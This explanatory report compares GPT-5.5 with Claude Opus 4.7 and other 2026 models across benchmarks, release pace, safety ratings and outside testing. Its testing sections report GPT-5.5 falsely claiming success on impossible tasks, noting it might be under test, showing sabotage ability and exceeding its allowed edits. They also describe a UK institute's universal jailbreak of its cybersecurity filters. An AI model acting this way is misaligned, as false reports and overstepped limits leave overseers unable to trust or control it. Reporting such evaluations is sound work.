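Another outside test, of building and diagnosing software systems, showed no clear difference between the models. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Opus 4.7 and 40.8% for GPT-5.5, each with a margin of error of more than six points. Claude had a clear lead only on SWE-Bench Pro, which has the most serious known faults of these programming tests. GPT-5.5 was therefore probably at least as good as Opus 4.7 at programming, which was useful for OpenAI because much of Anthropic's growth had come from coding.

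### The independent rankings

OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis early access to GPT-5.5 so the firm could test all five reasoning levels. The firm's Intelligence Index combined ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agentic work. GPT-5.5 scored 60 at the xhigh level, while Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 57 at their highest settings. GPT-5.5 also scored 57 at its medium level.

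Artificial Analysis also had the models attempt OpenAI's GDPval tasks and compared their work with each other's, instead of with a human professional's. It rated them on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rank players. GPT-5.5 led with 1785 points, about 30 more than Opus 4.7. On the usual Elo formula, the model with a 30-point lead should win

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−30/400)) = 54%

of direct comparisons. The independent result therefore supports OpenAI's claim to a lead in office work, but a customer who gave both models the same job would have preferred Claude's version almost half the time. Gemini was about 470 points behind, which corresponds to losing roughly 15 comparisons out of 16.

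GPT-5.5 ranked much lower on Arena.ai, a website where members of the public compare two anonymous answers to the same request and pick the better one. On 27 April, GPT-5.5 at the high reasoning level was seventh for text and ninth for web development, while Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* concludes that benchmarks measure what a model can accomplish and votes measure what it is like to work with.

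That is a reasonable reading, though Arena voters mostly judge how a finished answer reads or how a web page looks. They cannot easily tell whether an agent has worked correctly for an hour, and OpenAI was trying to sell that kind of use. For a business that wanted a chatbot for its staff, the votes may have been more informative than Terminal-Bench.

### Wrong answers and the Bank of New York

GPT-5.5's worst result came from AA-Omniscience, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index. The test has 6,000 expert-level questions about business, law, health, the humanities, science and software, which the model has to answer from memory. GPT-5.5 got 57% right, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded, but its "hallucination rate" was 86%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini.

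The rate is easy to misread. It does not mean that 86% of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis takes only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates what percentage of them it got wrong, as opposed to getting partly right or declining to answer:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined).

GPT-5.5 answered about 57 of every 100 questions correctly. Its hallucination rate of 86% means that about 37 of the other 43 were answered wrongly, while about 6 were partly right or left unanswered. A separate score, the Omniscience Index, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but has no penalty for declining to answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. GPT-5.5's score of 20 matches the difference between 57 and 37. Opus 4.7 scored 26, which together with its hallucination rate implies about 46 right answers and 20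 wrong ones.

Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 thus answered 11 more correctly than Claude, but also 17 more incorrectly. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A person looking for ideas might accept the extra errors, but a bank presumably wouldn't.

Yet the Bank of New York was among the model's most enthusiastic early customers. It had been testing GPT-5.5 for several weeks, alongside models from Anthropic and other rivals. Its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, told Goldman that GPT-5.5 showed "really impressive hallucination resistance" and was a "step change". She said better accuracy would help the bank expand its more than 220 uses of AI.

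One reason both findings can be true is that the bank and Artificial Analysis were probably making different comparisons. Russell described an improvement, but in the quoted remarks she did not claim that GPT-5.5 was more reliable than Claude. Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4, gaining 14 points on the Omniscience Index, mostly because it recalled more facts, although its hallucination rate also fell modestly.

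The second reason is that a bank seldom needs a model to answer obscure questions from memory. It is more likely to supply a contract or a set of accounts and ask about the contents. Suppose that, given the document, both models answer 98 of 100 questions correctly and answer the other two wrongly at their hallucination rates. On average, GPT-5.5 would then give 1.7 wrong answers (2 × 0.86) and Opus 4.7 would give 0.7 (2 × 0.36). The gap between them would shrink from 17 errors per 100 questions to one. At that level of accuracy, a bank could easily be pleased with either model.

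A model can still make up an answer when the document does not contain one. In Anthropic's announcement, Caitlin Colgrove, a co-founder of the data analysis company Hex, praised Opus 4.7 for reporting missing data instead of filling the gap with something plausible. GPT-5.5 had a related weakness as an agent. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave it an impossible programming task, it falsely reported success in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

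Russell gave no error rates, so her account doesn't establish how well the model did at the bank. But it is evidence that a closely regulated customer wanted GPT-5.5 despite its poor result on AA-Omniscience.

### Other early customers

OpenAI had nearly 200 early-access partners but quoted only a few, all favourable. The most informative account came from Dan Shipper, the chief executive of the software and media company Every. After spending days trying to fix a fault in a newly launched app, he had asked one of his best engineers to rewrite part of it. He later gave the broken version to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to see whether they would produce the same kind of rewrite. Only GPT-5.5 did. This was a single case, but Shipper knew what a good answer looked like before he ran the test.

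Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the design software company MagicPath, said GPT-5.5 merged two heavily altered versions of a program in about 20 minutes. An engineer at Nvidia compared losing access to the model to having a limb amputated. Nvidia supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, so its staff were not neutral.

Michael Truell, the chief executive of Cursor, called GPT-5.5 "noticeably smarter and more persistent" than GPT-5.4. In Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7, he called that model "very impressive" and reported that it scored 70% on Cursor's own test, up from 58% for Opus 4.6. Cursor sells a programming tool that works with models from several companies, so it benefits when both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improve. Neither statement helps a customer choose between the two companies, because each compares a model only with its predecessor.

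OpenAI also said that its finance team used Codex to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. It did not say which model Codex was using, so the time may have been saved by a model earlier than GPT-5.5. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that with so many releases it was "probably getting hard to distinguish one from another".

### The leading scores in late 2026

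Newer models soon overtook GPT-5.5. In a comparison published by R&D World (2026) in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, more than 21 points above GPT-5.5, and 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified. The gap was smallest in command-line work, GPT-5.5's strongest area in April. On the revised Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and GPT-5.5 83.4%. By 9 July, Fable 5 also led the Intelligence Index, one point ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026).

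In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the Index with harder tests, most of them private, which makes memorisation less likely. Scores on the new version cannot be compared with GPT-5.5's 60 on the old version. Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first, and GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

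OpenAI's models had become less prone to guessing, but GPT-6.2 Astra still had a hallucination rate of 59% on a slightly revised set of questions. It also scored no better than GPT-6 Astra in Artificial Analysis' ranking of coding agents. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in their own test of 11 specialised fields but judged it bad at software engineering. They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

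GPT-5.5 is still a reference point in these rankings. In a newer test of office work from Artificial Analysis, models carry out parts of business projects lasting several weeks. The test fixes GPT-5.5's rating at the medium reasoning level at 1000 Elo points and rates other models relative to it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in October with 1812. Artificial Analysis also uses GPT-5.5 and two other older models to grade newer models' work.

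## Why did GPT-5.5 follow GPT-5.4 by seven weeks, and how was it tested?

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later, on 23 April. That was an ordinary interval for OpenAI by then, though Goldman counted six weeks and called the turnaround "extremely fast". Work on the two models must have overlapped, because outside testers already had late versions of GPT-5.5 four weeks after GPT-5.4 came out. The testing was extensive, but OpenAI launched the model with one important check unfinished. British government testers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards and could not confirm that OpenAI's fixes worked.

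### The release dates

The table shows the main models from both companies. Most of the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *ChatGPT release notes*, and the last comes from Riley (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*.

| OpenAI model | Release date | Days since the model above | Anthropic's main releases before OpenAI's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
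| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Haiku 4.5 (15 October) |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | Opus 4.5 (24 November) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | Mythos Preview (7 April, limited), Opus 4.7 (16 April) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June) |
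| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 | Fable 5.1 (1 September) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 26 | Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 49 | |

The average gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was

(97 + 29 + 56 + 28 + 49) ÷ 5 ≈ 52 days,

and the median was 49. The four gaps between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 also average 52 days, so OpenAI's schedule was fast but not getting faster.

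These averages depend on what counts as a release. Without GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was 84 days, which makes the seven weeks to GPT-5.5 look shorter. The table also omits smaller OpenAI models, such as GPT-5.4 mini in March, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which came out in September. Anthropic did speed up in the first half of 2026. Its Opus models came out 73, 70 and then 42 days apart, and Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8.

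### Explanations for the pace

Goldman attributes the short interval to competition for enterprise customers and a shift to smaller, continuous updates. A third possible reason is that AI tools had sped up OpenAI's own work.

The best evidence that a rival could hurry OpenAI comes from December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1 and about a week after Altman declared a "code red". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition* reports that he moved teams from other projects to speed up development. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025) names both Claude and Gemini among the products he feared falling behind. But Simo said GPT-5.2 had been in preparation for months, so the code red can have affected only the last stage of the work.

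The evidence that competition with Anthropic influenced GPT-5.5's release date is circumstantial. OpenAI released the model 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a week after Opus 4.7, but has published nothing showing that it moved the date in response. OpenAI then took 77 days to release GPT-5.6, even though Anthropic released two stronger models in that time. By September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen off the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

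The evidence for smaller updates is better. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to combine the training methods of its Codex and GPT-5 lines, and GPT-5.4 then incorporated that model's coding abilities. A company that builds each model on the last can release one whenever it has a worthwhile improvement. Most of GPT-5.5's gains over GPT-5.4 were only a few points, and OpenAI called the model an "incremental but important step" towards AI that could solve problems such as cybersecurity.

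This explanation fits GPT-5.5 less well if OpenAI trained a new base model for it, as some reports said, because that would almost certainly have taken longer than seven weeks. Overlapping projects would explain both the new base and the short interval, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, contains good evidence of this overlap. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, began testing two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on 2 April, 28 days after GPT-5.4's launch.

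The time between two releases is therefore a poor guide to how long the second model took to build. If each model takes six months to build and a company starts a new one every seven weeks, it will still release them seven weeks apart, with three or four in progress at any time.

There is also some evidence that AI sped up the work. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". By GPT-5.5's launch, more than 85% of OpenAI's staff used Codex every week. Codex analysed several weeks of customer traffic and wrote new rules for dividing work among chips, which made the system produce text over 20% faster. GPT-5.5 itself helped find other improvements.

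But that example concerns running a finished model, and GPT-5.5's results on OpenAI's tests of research ability were less impressive. On 41 real faults from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4. On 20 harder problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest among OpenAI's models, at 5.8%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 could not match a capable mid-career research engineer.

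Overlapping projects and smaller updates are the best-supported explanation for the seven-week gap. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release models quickly and may have moved the launch by days or weeks. AI tools surely saved some time, but OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how much.

### What the pace meant for business customers

A business that relies on a model needs to test each replacement, because a new model can be better on average and still be worse at a particular job. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding sessions with both models, for example, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to ignore limits on what it could change, treat existing work as its own, or start acting when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of these lapses were minor, but they could matter to a company that lets an agent edit its software.

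Retesting takes a large customer a lot of work. The Bank of New York had more than 220 uses of AI. If an employee needed half a day to check each one, every new model would take about 110 days of work. At seven models a year, roughly OpenAI's rate, that would be 770 days, or three or four people working full time. Testing Anthropic's models as well would perhaps double that. In practice, a bank would skip some releases and check only its most important uses.

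A customer can't skip releases indefinitely, because OpenAI generally removes a model from ChatGPT 90 days after releasing its successor. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, 90 days after releasing GPT-5.2 and less than four months after launching GPT-5.1 itself. It planned to remove GPT-5.2 Thinking on 5 June, but removed the GPT-5.2 models on 12 June. It moved existing conversations to the corresponding GPT-5.5 models, so some customers started using GPT-5.5 without having chosen it.

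The notices confused people. In *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who lost the model around 10 June asked whether the 10 August shutdown date in OpenAI's documentation applied only to the API. Someone replied that they had found a notice counting the 90 days from GPT-5.5's launch, which would have given users until 22 July. The first user called the removal "a trust and continuity issue" for people who had built their work around one model. OpenAI often retires a model from ChatGPT without changing the API, so companies whose own software uses the API tend to have more time.

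Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a notice that GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, will also leave ChatGPT, on 23 December 2026, less than six months after its launch.

Customers also risked choosing a model that a rival would soon overtake. Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5 47 days after GPT-5.5. A company that took three months to approve new software would have finished approving GPT-5.5 two weeks after OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.6. Moving to the same supplier's next model is usually easy, since seats and API accounts cover new models. Changing suppliers takes more work, so a lead of a few points in April was a weak reason to choose one company over the other.

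Choosing the newest model could also be risky. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to it. Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers and restored it on 1 July.

### The High ratings

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, which cover three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The two main ratings are High and Critical, and each requires safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5, like GPT-5.4, as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. It treated GPT-5.5 as below High in self-improvement.

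In biology, a High rating means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had given GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. On 350 unpublished questions about problems in virology experiments, GPT-5.5 beat the median expert's score of 22.1%. But it had little ability to pick out the one protein in five that would attach to its target. In general biochemistry, it scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4, far below the 30-point jump that OpenAI had decided in advance would call for investigation.

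OpenAI would have rated GPT-5.5 Critical in cybersecurity if the model could do either of two things. The first was to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. The second was to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

GPT-5.5 was clearly better at hacking than GPT-5.4. It succeeded at least once in 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. To test whether it reached the Critical level, OpenAI also had it search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers, in runs lasting several days. It found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but never produced a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, it could search widely but was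 poor at judging which leads deserved more effort.

### The outside testers

Five outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI summarises their findings in the system card.

| Tester | Subject | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | At or near the top in expert knowledge; it refused detailed help with dangerous requests |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Biology and cybersecurity | No broad increase over GPT-5 in biology relevant to national security; experts saw a marginal gain in hacking over GPT-5.3-Codex |
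| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity and safeguards | It solved 90.5% of expert tasks within five tries (GPT-5.4: 71.4%); the institute broke the safeguards |
| Irregular, a security company | Cybersecurity | It solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios (GPT-5.4: 5), at much lower cost per success |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Little covert misbehaviour, apart from false reports of finished work; better at sabotage than earlier models |

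The nearly 200 early-access partners could show how the model behaved in ordinary work but could not replace specialists looking for dangerous abilities.

The most worrying result came from the UK institute, whose experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards whatever the request. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked.

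OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks its other outside testers had confirmed, but this doesn't show that the UK institute's technique had stopped working.

### Stricter filters and the one-day API delay

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests, and other models checked its conversations as they happened. A small, fast model first identified conversations about cybersecurity. A second model then classified the threat each answer might pose and blocked the most dangerous kinds. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the blocking to large-scale automated searches for security flaws and to attacks that combine several flaws. OpenAI could also restrict or ban accounts that were repeatedly flagged.

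Much of what the filters blocked was also legitimate security work. OpenAI warned that some users might find the filters "annoying initially". Companies and security specialists who had verified their identity could apply for fewer restrictions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

When a business builds GPT-5.5 into its own product through the API, OpenAI may not know who is typing the requests. OpenAI therefore let API customers attach an identifier to each of their users, so it could act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

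OpenAI delayed API access for a day because of such requirements. When it opened the API on 24 April, it added a description of the safeguards to the system card. One day is too short for much new testing, so the safeguards were presumably almost ready at launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to more than 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and every major web browser", and it did not want attackers to have the same help. (It was also short of computing capacity that spring, so a limited release had a practical advantage too.)

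The UK institute's results suggest that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were similarly good at hacking. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The best model the institute had tested, presumably Mythos Preview, succeeded in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result on shorter tasks, but its lead was also within the margin of error. Because the simulations had no active defences, they show little about attacks on well-protected companies, where the two models may have differed more.

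OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to a similar danger. OpenAI argued that many defenders needed these abilities and that it should not choose who got them. It sold GPT-5.5 widely and relied on filters to stop misuse. The UK jailbreak shows that a skilled attacker may get past those filters.

Anthropic's approach gave defenders a head start, which is valuable if they use it to repair their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox that it found with Mythos Preview. But the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that by September developers had repaired less than 1% of all the flaws the model had found. Despite the restrictions, a few unauthorised people also reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement.

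Limiting access was probably the safer choice in April, when nobody had yet shown that filters could withstand experts. It also hurt Anthropic commercially, because most businesses comparing the two companies that month could not buy its best model.

The two companies' approaches soon became more alike. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public as Fable 5, with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker Claude model. Customers with special permission could use Mythos 5, the same model with some of the filters removed. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, before its general release on 9 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra to selected enterprise customers first. According to Constellation Research, Astra was the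 first OpenAI model with Critical cybersecurity capability.

### Did the speed reduce the testing?

The short interval did not obviously lead OpenAI to run fewer tests. It reused the cybersecurity tests from GPT-5.4 and added the search for flaws in real software. It also published unflattering results, including the jailbreak.

There are signs, though, that OpenAI ran out of time or chose not to wait. SecureBio's testing ended on 9 April, two weeks before the launch. It had tested slightly different versions from the one OpenAI released, and planned to repeat its tests on the released model. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on typical ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.5 appeared to invent facts more often. OpenAI suspected a measurement error and promised to investigate after the release.

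The unverified safeguards are the strongest evidence that releasing GPT-5.5 quickly weakened its testing. The institute already had a working attack and needed only a correctly configured version to try it on. This test might have delayed the launch by days, or longer if the attack still worked. OpenAI's decision to launch without it is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, but the system card doesn't show whether competition with Anthropic influenced the decision.

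The system card, OpenAI's own account of its testing, lists the tests it ran, the scores and the checks that remained open. It omits the launch date OpenAI first planned, how many hours most of the testers had, and whether anyone asked for a delay. An internal safety group at OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, but there is no public record of its discussion.

The test results also have limits. OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound because better prompts or longer runs might raise them. The UK institute's scores were still rising at the highest token limits it tried. A model may also behave better when it detects a test than it would at work. In 22.1% of Apollo's samples, GPT-5.5's output mentioned that its behaviour might be under test, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4.

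### Proposals to limit the pace

By November 2026, leaders of both companies had proposed limits on the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to a company's own research, so it would not by itself prevent releases to customers every seven weeks.

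Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The plan would not restrict how often companies release models below the limit.

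## What else was released in the same week of April 2026?

GPT-5.5 was one of at least eight launches in nine days that might have interested businesses choosing AI tools. The most important of the others was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In the same period, Anthropic admitted that its own mistakes had made Claude Code worse for weeks, and Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic.

| Date | Launch | Could a business use it at once? |
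|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Yes, including through the API |
| 16 April | Codex update (OpenAI) | Yes |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | Yes, from Moonshot or on its own computers |
| 21 April | ChatGPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | Yes, in ChatGPT and Codex |
| 22 April | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Google) | Yes |
| 23 April | MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | Only as a public beta |
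| 23 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | In ChatGPT and Codex; API a day later |
| 24 April | DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | As a preview, from DeepSeek or on its own computers |

Most of these dates come from the companies' own pages. The research firm SemiAnalysis takes Kimi K2.6's date from Moonshot's channels, and Google's launch date comes from SiliconANGLE's *Maximizing Gemini* (2026).

### Claude Opus 4.7

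Anthropic aimed Opus 4.7 mainly at programmers with long, difficult tasks. It said users could now hand over coding work that had previously needed close supervision, because the model found ways to check its results before reporting back. Opus 4.7 could also read images of up to about 3.75 megapixels, more than three times the earlier limit, which helps agents work from dense screenshots or detailed diagrams. It made better use of notes saved in files, so users had less to explain at the start of each session.

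Opus 4.7 was available immediately in all of Anthropic's products, through the API, and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, so prompts that had worked well with older models could give unexpected results.

Opus 4.7 also divided text into tokens differently. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but the same text could now produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens, making it up to 35% more expensive to process. The model also reasoned at greater length on hard problems, which added output tokens. Anthropic found that overall token use improved on its own coding test, but it advised customers to measure the difference on their own work. It also added an "xhigh" reasoning level and, in a test version, budgets to guide how many tokens the model used on a long task.

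Anthropic used the launch of Opus 4.7 to test safeguards it would need before releasing models like Claude Mythos Preview more widely. It tried to weaken Opus 4.7's hacking skills during training, and it blocked high-risk requests while letting security professionals apply for an exemption. It also acknowledged that Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026).

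Early reception of Opus 4.7 was mixed. The testers Anthropic quoted were enthusiastic, and voters on Arena.ai favoured Claude Opus models. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, ranked Opus 4.7 third of the 176 models it was then tracking. But the security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with around 30% for OpenAI's models.

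*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the Veracode result as a sign that Claude's code had recently become worse. The figures don't support this, because two older Claude models had scored 51% and 50%. They suggest a lasting weakness compared with OpenAI's models, which would matter just as much to a buyer.

### The faults in Claude Code

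Users had been complaining since March that Claude Code was getting worse. On 23 April, the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes the company had made.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could raise the level again, but most kept the default. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

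On 26 March, Anthropic tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour by deleting Claude's old reasoning when the user returned. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also broke caching, which reduces the computation needed to reread a long conversation, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

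On 16 April, along with Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader testing later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Anyone who tried Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during its first four days was therefore using a slightly impaired version. The three changes also affected Cowork, but not businesses that used Claude through the API.

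The explanation is detailed and fits the complaints. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) accepts that the problems were real and that the models themselves did not cause them.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had been saving scarce computing power. All three changes were meant to make Claude Code faster or less wordy, and less reasoning and shorter answers use less computing power. Anthropic denied ever intentionally degrading its models, but told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, especially at peak hours. That week it also tested withholding Claude Code from about 2% of new subscribers to its $20 Pro plan. The shortage was real, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the three changes, and the delays and wordiness that Anthropic describes are enough to explain them.

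Anthropic's slow response made matters worse. Its executives had first defended some of the changes as improvements that users had asked for, and some users felt "gaslit". Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that the full explanation came about seven weeks after the first fault. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's test found a 3% drop, but Kennedy's team used a different measure that included defects and unfinished tasks.

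Some users told Nolan or wrote online that they had cancelled their subscriptions, though nobody has published a count. The timing was excellent for OpenAI, because programmers already annoyed with Claude Code got a new model to try in Codex on the day Anthropic confirmed their complaints. Any move to Codex in late April could therefore be due as much to Anthropic's mistakes as to GPT-5.5.

### The other launches by OpenAI and Google

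On 16 April, OpenAI updated Codex so that the agent could operate other programs on a user's computer, according to *Codex for (almost) everything* (OpenAI, 2026). Five days later, *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (OpenAI, 2026) announced Codex Labs and partnerships with large consulting firms to bring the agent to thousands of engineering organisations. It also reported more than 4 million weekly users, up from 3 million two weeks earlier, so the 4 million Codex users that OpenAI cited at GPT-5.5's launch were weekly users.

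ChatGPT Images 2.0 was the only image generator among the week's main launches. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) describes it as part of an effort to appeal to professionals. It could search the web, plan a layout and produce a consistent set of images, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026). A company could use it to make a series of slides or diagrams, and GPT-5.5's coding and research skills would not be a substitute for that.

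Google launched a platform on which a business can build agents, give each one an identity and permissions, and keep a record of what it does (Kurian, 2026, *Welcome to Google Cloud Next ‘26*). A large company with hundreds of agents needs such controls whichever model it uses. The platform offered Claude alongside Google's own Gemini models, and Google added Opus 4.7 that day, so it could earn money even from a customer who preferred Anthropic's model.

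### The Chinese models

The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek released or promised their models with open weights. Open weights are the published numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with enough computing power can use them to run the model. A business can then keep its data on its own machines, which it could not do with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

Moonshot designed Kimi K2.6 for long programming jobs and for dividing work among up to 300 agents at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes the model spending 13 hours reworking a financial exchange's software, changing more than 4,000 lines and nearly tripling the software's typical speed. That example is Moonshot's own, but the model also scored 58.6% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the same score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 three days later.

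Moonshot used its own test setup, so the tie is not exact. GPT-5.5 was also well ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 82.7% to Kimi's 66.7%. Still, a buyer comparing the two announcements could see what Brockman meant when he told reporters that new models were becoming hard to tell apart. The products differed more clearly in price and in where customers could run them.

Xiaomi, best known for its phones, released MiMo-V2.5-Pro as a public beta, then published the weights around 28 April under a licence that allows free commercial use. In Xiaomi's main demonstration, the model took 4.3 hours to write a program that translates code for a computer to run, and passed all 233 hidden tests. The task was a Peking University course project that usually takes students several weeks. Xiaomi mainly promoted the model's efficiency, reporting that it used 42% fewer tokens than Kimi K2.6 to reach the same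 score on a test of agents.

DeepSeek released two preview models on 24 April, with the API and the weights available the same day. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, calls the larger one, V4-Pro, "almost on the frontier" and quotes DeepSeek's estimate that it was three to six months behind the best models. Its price was $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. The insurer that would pay GPT-5.5 rates of $250 a month to summarise 10,000 letters would pay V4-Pro

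10,000 × (2,000 × $1.74 + 500 × $3.48) ÷ 1,000,000 = about $52,

if both models used the same number of tokens. According to DeepSeek (2026), the models also worked inside Claude Code. A programmer could therefore keep Anthropic's agent but pay DeepSeek for the tokens.

These models threatened OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices more than their current sales. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) puts Moonshot's annual recurring revenue at more than $100 million after the release of its previous model. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was above $30 billion.

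### Google's investment in Anthropic

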